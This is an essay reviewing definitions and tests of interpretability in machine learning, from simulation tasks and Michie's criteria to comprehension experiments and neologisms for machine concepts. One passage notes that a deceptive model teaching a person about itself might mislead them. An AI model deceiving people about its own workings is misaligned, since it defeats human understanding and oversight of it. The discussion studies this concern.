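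In counterfactual simulation, people see an explanation, an input and the model's output, and have to say what would change the output. A crate 20 decimetres long that weighs 4 kilograms scores 8 and falls in class 2. A reader of the formula can work out that it would move to class 1 if it were longer than 25 decimetres or heavier than 5 kilograms. A reader of the rule might suggest a length of 30 decimetres. This is also correct, since the score would be 10, but it is a bigger change than necessary.

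Doshi-Velez and Kim regard an existing test, intrusion detection, as a form of forward simulation. In this test, people try to tell a model's real output from a corrupted one. Silva and colleagues describe a version for programs that represent words as lists of numbers. For each position in the list, researchers take the five words with the highest values and add an intruder. Most people who see "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet" can tell that "quickly" doesn't belong, which suggests that this position stands for something like parts of a house.

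### What tasks and explanations have in common

Testing every method on every real task would be impossible, so Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each task and a column for each method. One entry might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Researchers could then look for underlying factors that predict the missing entries, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. Filling in even part of the table would be expensive, so they also propose hypotheses about the factors, which researchers could test with simpler experiments.

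Some of these concern the task. People may need to understand a model's general patterns or the reasons for a single decision. They may have seconds at a bedside or days in a laboratory. It may also matter what the problem statement leaves out, and how much. The same kinds of explanation may suit jobs as different as preventing medical errors and moderating social media, because both involve quick decisions about single cases.

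The hypotheses about methods start from "cognitive chunks", which Doshi-Velez and Kim define as the basic units of explanation. A chunk may be a raw attribute, a typical past case, or a concept experts use to group details, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. Explanations can differ in which chunks they use, how many they use and how they combine them. The crate formula and the short rule have the same two chunks, length and weight, but the formula adds them and the rule joins them with "and". Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether people find some ways of combining chunks more natural than others, and leave the answer to experiments.

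They also expect expertise to affect which chunks a person has. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller but more opaque one, in which case ranking the models by their number of weights would give the wrong order. Kovalerchuk and colleagues similarly want explanations in the terms of the domain, but they require this of every explanation, while Doshi-Velez and Kim treat the benefit of familiar terms as something to test.

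### A working model of the machine

Forward simulation comes close to testing whether a person has gained a working model, in Craik's sense, of the machine. The test is imperfect because someone could answer from a memorised table of inputs and outputs, as a sailor can predict tides from a tide table. New inputs make memorising less useful, and counterfactual questions are even harder to answer from memory, since they are about changes nobody has made.

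Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish functional mental models, which are enough to operate something, from structural ones, which include how and why it works. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it lights the bulb, while someone with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and can apply this knowledge to other circuits. People with either kind of model could pass a forward simulation test if the questions stayed close to ordinary use.

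Both simulation tasks concern only the machine, so the harbour clerk could pass them with the tide predictor and still be unable to explain the tide. Application-grounded evaluation also involves the world, because the number of broken crates depends on how crates actually break. But packers might break fewer crates just by obeying the model's warnings, so the experiment needs a group that sees only the predictions.

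### Understandable to whom

The definition requires only that the terms be understandable "to a human". Taken literally, this would make the crate formula interpretable if one engineer understood it, even if every packer found it baffling. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that attempts to explain models will lack a well-defined goal until researchers settle what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision.

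Sokol and Flach make the audience explicit by defining explainability as a process of reasoning that produces understanding in a selected group of people, given their background knowledge and the context. A review by NIST, the US standards institute, offers psychological support for this. It found that people's personality traits and skills affect how well they can draw meaning from precise explanations of a model's output, and concluded that systems should tailor their output to different types of user.

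Doshi-Velez and Kim can reply that expertise is already among their hypotheses, and that any experiment with people has a specific audience. This is fair, but it means the definition is incomplete until researchers name the people and the task. "Linear models are interpretable" names neither. An experiment could refute a more complete claim, such as "packers can use this formula to predict which crates the model will reject."

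### Clear but false accounts

The definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who try to satisfy people's subjective demands might, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He pointed out that people do this too, as when colleges attribute admissions to "leadership" or "originality" and so disguise racial or gender discrimination. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) also warns about false but convincing explanations, and treats faithfulness to the model's logic as essential.

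The simulation tasks answer part of this objection. Suppose someone tells the packers that the model puts a crate in class 1 whenever it weighs more than 5 kilograms. This is clear but false, and forward simulation would expose it as soon as the packers met the crate that is 50 decimetres long and weighs half a kilogram. Forward simulation might miss a subtler falsehood. If the firm painted every crate in class 1 red, packers who believed that the model responded to colour would predict its output perfectly. Counterfactual simulation could catch this mistake, because they would expect grey paint to change the output. Forced choice could miss both falsehoods, since it measures only what people prefer. How well the definition protects against false accounts therefore depends on which test a researcher picks.

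### An undefined or unnecessary concept

Lipton doubts that interpretability is a single concept. Some researchers use the word for transparency, which concerns how a model works, and others for explanations given after the fact, which may be useful even if they don't show how the model works. Transparency has several meanings, including simulatability, which requires that a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. By this standard, a linear model with thousands of attributes may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton advises anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to choose a specific definition first.

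The 2017 definition doesn't follow this advice, because "explain or present" covers both uses of the word. The proposed experiments follow it better. Forward simulation, for instance, lets researchers measure something like simulatability, although a person may predict an output without going through the model's calculations.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan makes the more radical objection that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Krishnan argues that treating it as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem and hides other solutions. According to Pedeferri's summary of the paper (2021), Krishnan also argues that describing what caused an output may not justify it. A person who is asked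 for the reasons behind an answer and describes neurons firing has not given any. However, Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

The incompleteness argument is the natural reply to Krishnan's advice to concentrate on the ends. That advice works when people can state the ends. A lender who wants equal approval rates for men and women, for example, can check them without understanding the model. But nobody could have set out to measure the effect of aggressive treatment on asthma patients' apparent risk without first suspecting it. People found this effect by reading the model, so interpretability was more than an indirect way of checking a goal they already had.

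### Explaining without understanding

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, object from the opposite side, arguing that every neural network is already explainable, however complex it is. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast density in mammograms. To explain one classification in Hempel and Oppenheim's way, someone could list all the network's weights and connections, along with the numbers that represent the image, and deduce the output from them. A longer list would make the deduction harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction. They make similar arguments for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations.

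On this view, complexity can interfere only with understanding, which depends partly on the person. Interpretation means producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. People might replace an unexplained symbol with "radiologically white tissue", restrict the explanation to a single patient, or approximate the network with a simpler model. Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation.

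The 2017 definition is ambiguous. If "in understandable terms" applies only to "present", then a list of a network's weights explains its output and the network is interpretable, which can't be what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant. If the phrase also applies to "explain", the definition is about understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reject the idea that an account must produce understanding to be an explanation, and note that learners often explain things before they understand them. The disagreement is partly verbal, since both sides agree that the list is little use to a radiologist. But separating explanation from understanding reminds researchers that a simplified account stands in for a complete one, and that they should check how well the two match.

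Erasmus and colleagues also point out that two explanations can have exactly the same structure, yet a person may understand only one of them, just as someone may understand a sentence in English but not its translation. So the shared structure that makes something a model, for Craik, isn't enough to make it understandable.

### Later definitions

Kim has since moved towards explanations that adapt to the reader. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a large language model should act as a teacher and help a person understand it over a long conversation. The model would estimate what the person knows and where they are confused, and the person would gradually form a better mental model of it. They cite Johnson-Laird, among others, for the meaning of "mental model", which links the paper to Craik's idea.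 They also value human understanding for its own sake, whereas the 2017 paper presents interpretability mainly as a way to check other goals.

They say researchers can't evaluate mental models directly, so they use tests much like those proposed in 2017 instead. If a model teaches someone that it prefers flowery answers, researchers can show the person new answers and compare the person's guesses with the model's own judgements. If they can't obtain the model's judgements, they can measure whether the person gets better at a task, such as chess. Functionally grounded evaluation is a poor fit here because there is no finished explanation to score until a person has taken part. Other language models might replace people during development, though.

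Kim and colleagues concede that models can't necessarily identify the causes of their own behavior, and that a deceptive model might mislead the person it is teaching. They think direct inspection of a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. Agentic interpretability is therefore weakest in one of the cases that motivated the 2017 paper, where people want an explanation because they can't test a system completely.

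Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that there is no universal consensus on the technical meanings of "interpretability" and "explainability", although people share a fuzzy notion of both. Mumuni and Mumuni themselves use the two words interchangeably. Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 wording has spread so widely that *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) attributes a nearly identical sentence to Gilpin and colleagues.

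*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) accepts Doshi-Velez and Kim's warning that, without clear criteria, researchers may favour methods that appeal to intuition over those that are useful in practice. But it says evaluation should focus on the specific interventions and decisions an insight makes possible, including improvements to the model. By that standard, a discovery that let programmers correct the crate model could be valuable even if no packer understood the formula. Kim and colleagues would count the packers' understanding as a benefit in itself.

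## The informal criteria and the attempts to measure them

Kovalerchuk and colleagues observe that people often define an explanation by listing the qualities they want it to have. They give six and cite three works for the whole list: Craik's book, Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, and *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* by Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017). They don't say which quality comes from which work, and few of the qualities appear as requirements in any of the three. The column for Craik covers chapter 5, where he defines a model.

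| An explanation should | Craik | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Doran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| be meaningful to a domain expert | No | Only as a hypothesis about what experts prefer | No, the audience varies |
| use natural language and easy representations | No | "Understandable terms", but not natural language | Partly, as words or pictures beside the output |
| use domain knowledge, not outside machine-learning concepts | No | Only as a hypothesis | Partly, in a proposal for future systems |
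| give arguments for or against the prediction | No | No | No |
| say why the model made this prediction and not another | No | Only as a test of the reader | No |
| show how the model maps inputs to outputs mathematically | Only loosely, as shared structure | No | Yes, almost word for word |

Craik's chapter has little in common with the list because it doesn't mention an audience. He values models partly because they let people try out alternatives, but he means alternative designs for a bridge, not alternative predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise more of the qualities, usually as hypotheses to test. Their counterfactual simulation comes close to the list's criterion that an explanation should answer "why not the alternative?", but the reader has to work out the answer.

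None of the three works calls for arguments for or against a prediction. The wording probably comes from *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), which Kovalerchuk and colleagues summarise in their next subsection. That paper describes argument-based machine learning, in which experts attach "positive or negative arguments" to some of the training examples. It also gives regression and generalized additive models (which add up a separate curve for each attribute) as examples of interpretable systems, the same two examples that the list gives for its mathematical mapping. But in argument-based learning experts give the arguments to the program, whereas in the list people are meant to receive them.

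There is also some evidence that explaining why a program did something helps people more than explaining why it didn't do something else. Muggleton and colleagues report a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, who showed people examples of a program's behaviour with various automatic explanations. People who were told why the program had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it had not acted in some other way understood it less well, though they still performed adequately.

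### Four notions of explainable AI

Doran and colleagues searched ten years of conference proceedings for words such as "explain". Cognitive scientists used these words far more often than machine-learning researchers did, typically alongside "participant" and "task", while machine-learning researchers wrote about models and data. Doran and colleagues then distinguished several notions that these communities tend to conflate.

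An opaque system gives its user predictions but no insight into how it reaches them, either because a company keeps the program secret or because inspecting it would reveal nothing useful. An interpretable system lets the user study and understand how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. Doran and colleagues give the example of a regression model, whose user can compare the weights to see the relative importance of each attribute.

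Kovalerchuk and colleagues reject this practice, so in their view the main example of one quality on their list doesn't have that quality. The quality also conflicts with the demand to avoid machine-learning concepts from outside the domain. They are reporting what other people want, so they aren't contradicting themselves, but they don't point out the conflict. Muggleton and colleagues are more critical. They say that interpretability in this sense is almost exclusively a mathematical property of the model, and that domain experts still have to interpret the model afterwards. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, think this kind of interpretability may be enough for internal purposes but not once a system interacts with the public.

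The two demands are compatible in some domains. Tidal analysts work with sums of oscillations, so the tide formula uses the terms of their field and shows them the mapping. Packers don't add decimetres to kilograms, so the crate formula can show them the mapping only in terms foreign to their work.

A comprehensible system accompanies its output with symbols, usually words or pictures, that the user can relate to the input. A neural network might print "long" and "heavy" beside its prediction that a crate will break, and a packer could work out the connection. The network itself can remain opaque. Comprehensibility is a matter of degree because it depends on how easily the user can make sense of the symbols. Doran and colleagues compare a comprehensible system to a doctor who tells a patient a few high-level findings from the tests, and an interpretable system to a doctor who can show colleagues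 the technical route from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis.

Doran and colleagues argue that neither kind of system explains its decisions, because the user has to do the reasoning. Two users with different background knowledge may then explain the same decision differently, which can be dangerous. A truly explainable system would do this reasoning itself, by combining the symbols with a store of domain knowledge. If the store included the fact that long crates sag under heavy loads, the system could deduce why this crate is likely to break.

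A weakness of this proposal is that the reasoning would start from the words "long" and "heavy", not from the network's calculations. If the network had relied on something else, such as the customer's address, the system could still explain correctly why crates break, but its explanation of the model would be wrong.

### Causes and completeness

The computer scientist Tim Miller defines interpretability as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, according to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020). This is more demanding than being able to predict the decision, which a person could do with a memorised table. But the cause of a program's decision is something in the program or its input, so a packer could understand that cause completely and still have no idea why the crate would break.

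Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judge an explanation by two standards. It is interpretable if it describes the system simply enough for a person to understand, in terms meaningful to them. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A list of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete, but nobody could follow one for ResNet, a well-known image classifier that uses about 50 million parameters and ten billion operations to process a single image. The crate formula avoids this problem because its complete description fits on one line.

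Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify a description to increase trust if users can't understand the limits of the simplification. They also cite Herman's warning that people favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on people's ratings may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Doran and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that completeness is desirable. A doctor, for example, may reasonably build on a patient's inaccurate ideas, or leave out worrying details that don't affect the treatment. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a patient can usually ask the doctor for more detail. Gilpin and colleagues likewise want systems to offer more detailed descriptions, even if these are harder to interpret, and want researchers to judge a method across the whole range from simple to complete.

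### Michie's three criteria

Kovalerchuk and colleagues ask how anyone could check whether an explanation has the qualities on their list. Google's explanation service, for example, could draw a box around a face and mark its features, but they ask whether this explains anything if nobody says in understandable terms how the program derived the box. For testable criteria, they turn to three that Donald Michie proposed for machine learning in 1988.

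A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a set of logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also convey what it has learned to people well enough that they perform better than people who studied only the training data.

Symbolic form doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the result. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. The trees used carefully chosen properties of the board, but were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. Michie's ultra-strong criterion would exclude such trees. However, *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out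 that he didn't propose a way to measure how intelligible a program's message is. Muggleton and colleagues supplied such a measure thirty years later.

### Measuring comprehension

They took the idea from school reading tests, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. Here the passage is a logic program, P, and the readers come from a population, S. The main definitions are:

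- Comprehensibility, C(S, P), is the average accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again.
- Inspection time, T(S, P), is the average time they spend studying P before they apply it.
- Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the number of times that predicates, functions and variables occur in P. A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation, such as "father".

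A program that defines "great-grandparent" using only "father" and "mother" needs eight rules, one for each way of combining three parents. Each rule contains four predicates and eight variables, so the textual complexity is 8 × 12 = 96. If the program first defines a helper predicate meaning "parent", it needs only three rules and the complexity falls to 24.

Muggleton and colleagues tested whether such helpers make programs easier to understand. They gave 78 cognitive science students with some training in logic programming four programs that defined family relations under uninformative names such as "p". The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the relation. Those who named it correctly scored higher. On the "ancestor" program, for example, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Programs with familiar words such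 as "father" were easier to understand than programs with meaningless codes, which supports the preference in the list for terms people already know.

Textual complexity was a poor guide to difficulty. The helper predicate made at most a marginal difference for "great-grandparent", and only when the students had meaningless codes and didn't have to name the relation first (p = 0.09). "Ancestor" has a complexity of 30 without a helper, but 32 students named it correctly, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". Its definition refers to itself, since an ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor, and counting symbols doesn't capture how hard that is to follow. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the questions about "ancestor" always came at the end.

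Kovalerchuk and colleagues cite these three definitions to dispute Molnar's statement that interpretability has no mathematical definition. But only textual complexity can be calculated without testing people, and it is the least convincing of the three as a measure of understanding. Comprehensibility has to be measured by experiment, and the result may vary with the people tested.

### The first demonstration of ultra-strong learning

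In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the "grandparent" relation as a rule in an invented chemistry. They gave the observations and some positive and negative examples to Metagol, a program that learns logical rules, and it found the correct definition. They then recruited 43 students with a good background in logic programming. Twenty-two tried to find the rule from the same examples and took a test, then read Metagol's rules and took a similar test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, then read the rules and took only the later test.

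Only one student found the correct rule unaided. Excluding that student, the first group averaged 1.76 out of 7 before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards, a highly significant improvement. The second group averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24. The second group had no practice on the first test and still did far better than 1.76, so practice can't account for most of the first group's improvement.

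Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The experiment is good evidence that people can apply some rules they couldn't have discovered. But the students already knew the programming language the rules were written in, and the experiment didn't compare the rules with any other form of explanation. It therefore can't show that logical rules teach people better than, say, a decision tree or a well-chosen set of examples.

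### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues, who include Muggleton and Schmid, asked whether explanations from a machine could also do harm. They define the explanatory effect as

E = C_explained − C_unaided

where the two terms are people's average accuracy after studying the examples with and without an explanation. The explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative.

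They first tried explaining noughts and crosses to university students, German schoolchildren and online workers, but found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the children. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by occupying all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

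The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling initial scores, divided equally between two groups. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then took a test with another 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, but only one group saw explanations, in words and pictures, that the researchers had derived from a learned program.

The explanations made no difference in positions where the player could win in one move. In positions that needed two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without them (p = 0.028). These positions have a short rule, which is to make a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none. In positions that needed three moves, people's scores fell after they read the explanations (p = 0.005). The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, which would not be statistically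 significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position.

Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window". An explanation is harmful if learning it means searching through too many possible rules, and it brings no benefit unless applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. They estimate the number of possible programs with n rules as

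mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of basic concepts and j the greatest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the number is 2^(5n). That gives 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. The three-move strategy takes seven rules. Judging by people's written descriptions of their strategies, the online workers could manage two rules and a small group of students could manage four.

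The account is plausible but not yet well tested, because Ai and colleagues estimated these limits from the same experiment they used to confirm the theory. A better test would measure people's limits first and then predict which explanations will harm them.

### Is better performance enough?

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measures understanding by people's predictions rather than by asking whether they understand, because their own reports may be biased. It found that explanations written by large language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which involves choosing the most useful examples to ask about.

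But people can perform better without learning why anything happens. In the invented chemistry, the students learned to apply a rule for the word "exothermic", which normally describes reactions that give off heat. They couldn't have learned why any of the reactions gave off heat, because the rule wasn't based on real chemistry. They were like the harbour clerk, who can predict the tides without having heard of the moon's pull.

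A false account may even improve performance. If packers believed that evil spirits lived in long, heavy crates, they might handle them more gently and break fewer. Besold and Uckelman require an explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question, to enable the hearer to act in a more informed way and to be at least approximately true. These conditions would exclude the packers' account or at least make it a bad explanation. In their own example, a story about Zeus may satisfy a listener and suggest something to do about thunder, but it is a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth. They leave open how much truth an explanation needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) welcomes Michie's ultra-strong criterion because it makes explanation an empirical question, but adds that a scientific explanation must also be connected to the evidence, model, deduction or experiment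 behind the conclusion.

Better performance is not necessary either. The three-move strategy was correct, and a strong player might have learned from the same words that confused the online workers. Erasmus and colleagues would say that it explained the winning moves to both, but only the strong player understood. People who learn the most from an explanation can also score worse on the test. A doctor who read that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would rightly refuse to rely on that rule. On new cases from the same hospital records, where the pattern still held, that doctor would probably predict less accurately than someone who believed the rule.

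## Quasi-explanations and the rule against foreign terms

The doctor who refuses to rely on the asthma rule understands it but rejects it because of other medical knowledge. Kovalerchuk and colleagues base their definitions on this difference between understanding a model and accepting it.

### Explained, explainable and quasi-explainable models

Their example is a rule that a program might learn as one branch of a decision tree:

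if x₁ > 5 and x₂ < 7 and x₃ > 10, then the case belongs to class 1

Suppose the three attributes are familiar measurements in some field, and the rule is accurate on new cases as well as old ones. An expert in the field can read and apply the rule but may have no idea why it works. The model is then explainable but not explained. Science often goes through this stage, as when Kepler described the motions of the planets before physicists had a theory to account for them.

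Kovalerchuk and colleagues define three terms:

- A model is *explained* if a domain expert accepts it because of both empirical evidence that it is accurate enough and domain knowledge, theory or reasoning from beyond the data set.
- A model is *explainable* if a domain expert understands what it says and how to apply it to new cases, but does not yet accept it as consistent or causal on the basis of such knowledge.
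- A model is *quasi-explainable* if the statements that explain it contain terms foreign to the domain.

They also give a second version of "explainable", under which a model qualifies if its presentation uses only domain terms, "without terms that have no meaning in the domain yet". They offer this as a restatement, but the two versions differ. Under the first, a model stops being explainable once the expert accepts it, so they presumably mean "merely explainable". The second restricts only the wording, so a model can meet it even if nobody can follow the result. They describe a decision tree with 50 conditions on one branch, which hardly anyone could trace. If every condition used a domain term, the branch would be explainable in the second sense but not the first.

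The foreign terms come from machine learning, such as distances, weights and hidden layers. The short crate rule, "at least 30 decimetres and at least 4 kilograms", contains none of these, so it is explainable to a packer. It becomes explained if the packer accepts it on the grounds that long crates sag under heavy loads. The crate formula uses weights and a sum, so it is quasi-explainable at best. Kovalerchuk and colleagues ask researchers to stop treating quasi-explanations as the final goal, but not to stop building models like the formula.

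An expert may also hesitate over a model that uses familiar words because the words don't correspond exactly to the numbers. A doctor is sure that high blood pressure matters for heart problems, but less sure which reading counts as "high". In earlier work, Kovalerchuk and other colleagues dealt with this by building two models. A radiologist wrote rules with words such as "large", and a program learned rules with exact thresholds. The radiologist then compared the two sets and confirmed or rejected the program's rules.

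### The boat and the tumour

Kovalerchuk and colleagues illustrate quasi-explanation with a photograph that a neural network labels "boat". A heat map highlights the pixels that contributed most to the label, and a person can see a mast in them. The heat map contains only pixels, so the viewer has to supply the concept of a mast and the knowledge that boats have masts. They call this explaining one black box with another, because the heat map doesn't explain why these are the right pixels.

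In medicine the viewer may be unable to supply the missing concept. If a radiologist can't match the highlighted pixels in a scan to a tumour, the pixels explain nothing to them, and they may even deny that the pixels show a tumour. A programmer could explain how the software selected the pixels. A common method is to trace gradients backwards through the network, which amounts to calculating how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. But this explanation is in the terms of machine learning, and doesn't tell the radiologist why those pixels are the right ones in the terms of radiology.

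The boat example proves less than the medical one. Every explanation relies on concepts the hearer already has, and an experienced radiologist may teach a student by pointing at a shadow and saying nothing. The danger is that the viewer will supply the wrong concept and never find out.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found evidence of this danger. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, some of which were wrong. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how far each one relied on the picture. They then showed heat maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about equally likely to be very confident whether they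 were right or wrong. They had the vocabulary they needed, since everyone knew what a cab and a caption were, but the highlighted pixels didn't determine which concept to apply.

### The argument and its premises

Kovalerchuk and colleagues don't set out their case against foreign terms step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. An explanation must make sense to the person who will use it.
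2. The user of a predictive model is usually a domain expert, who thinks in the terms of the domain.
3. Terms from outside the domain don't make sense to such a person.
4. Therefore, a statement that relies on those terms doesn't explain the model to its user.

Erasmus and his co-authors would reject the first premise, since they think an account can explain something even if its hearer doesn't understand it. But anyone who accepts the premise must also accept that what counts as an explanation depends on who hears it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues accept this when they say that gradient tracing can be a deep explanation for a computer scientist but not for a radiologist. A programmer debugging the network is also a user, and "hidden layer" is a term from that user's domain.

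Kovalerchuk and colleagues note that a physician and a staffing planner in the same hospital need different explanations, and that not every term in a domain's vocabulary works well in an explanation. Sokol and Flach go further and describe understanding as a continuous spectrum that depends on each person's background knowledge. This makes it hard to divide explanations into two kinds by checking whether their terms belong to the domain. A better rule would be to use terms that the particular reader understands. Domain terms are a good first guess when that reader is a doctor or a lender.

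The third premise is the weakest, because people can learn new terms. Radiologists speak of "T2-weighted" images, although T2 comes from the physics of magnetic resonance and would have meant nothing to a radiologist in 1940. The second version of "explainable" allows for this with the word "yet", but it includes no rule for when a developer should translate a foreign term and when to teach it.

Sometimes an explanation depends mostly on the foreign term. Sokol and Flach quote the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because feathers and wing shapes make sense only after one has learned some aerodynamics. A rule that limited ornithologists to the words they already used for birds would have excluded the aerodynamic explanation.

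Kovalerchuk and colleagues leave several of these problems open. They ask how far an explanation can include foreign terms and still be useful, and admit that the demand to "make sense to the domain expert" is too vague to apply. They also ask what would count as an explanation in a domain with little theory, such as predicting the ratings of a new film, or in one whose experts disagree. By their definitions, a model of film ratings could be explainable, since people understand terms like "comedy", but it would be hard to count it as explained without a body of knowledge that gave someone grounds to accept it. Where experts disagree, the same model might be explained for one expert and only explainable for another.

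### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even the shared ones differ on close inspection. Their best-known example is a move AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore want people to coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts and to teach machines new words for human ones.

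A good new word has to be at a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Similarly, a complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone understand it, and a record of its inputs and outputs is too coarse. The concept also has to be only just beyond what the learner can already grasp alone. Once people have the word, they can combine it with others, as English speakers combine "house" with "boat".

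Their most serious objection to the rule is that familiar terms encourage people to see what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept its own label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered. Under the rule, the plain word "sentiment" would be the better label, although it would hide the difference.

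Research on chess gives their premise mixed support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself without seeing any human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from the deeper ones. The networks' concepts therefore overlap partly with human ones. The lower accuracy shows that human concepts are harder to find in the deeper layers, but it doesn't show that nameless concepts have replaced them.

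Hewitt and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that superhuman machines are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, in response to the suggestion that larger models will come to share ours. They remind those who want a complete map of a network's circuits that biologists have mapped every neural connection in a small worm without gaining a meaningful understanding of it.

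They concede much more to the objection that existing words are enough. They agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. The title of their paper is thus stronger than its argument, which is mainly about convenience. Convenience matters because a person can follow only so many ideas at once, and one new word can replace a paragraph. But if such a paragraph can always be written, an explanation in domain terms remains possible.

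Their experiments also fit this weaker claim. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a language model and adjusted only the numbers in its embedding until prompts containing the word produced the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, they had Google's model Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to mean the answers it rated highly. Requests for an "extremely" good answer in this sense produced effusive writing, and requests for the reverse produced a refusal. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The word helped the researchers learn something about the model, but they could report what they learned in plain English.

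In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested such descriptions. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones, then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the target, the long descriptions moved it 83%, and the first synonym that the model suggested moved it only 25%. Long descriptions in existing words therefore worked nearly as well as new words. However, people already have all seven concepts, and a concept that only machines have might be harder to describe.

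As a synonym for a word that meant "one sentence long", the model gave "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length of the model's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a second Google model also gave much shorter answers. If a model used "lack" this way in an explanation, the explanation would pass the rule against foreign terms but mislead its readers, because no English speaker would expect the word to have this meaning.

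### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether experts could learn concepts that have no name. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher throughout.

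The researchers tested these directions by trying to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero using example positions, and they discarded 97.6% as useless. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, since people probably knew those already.

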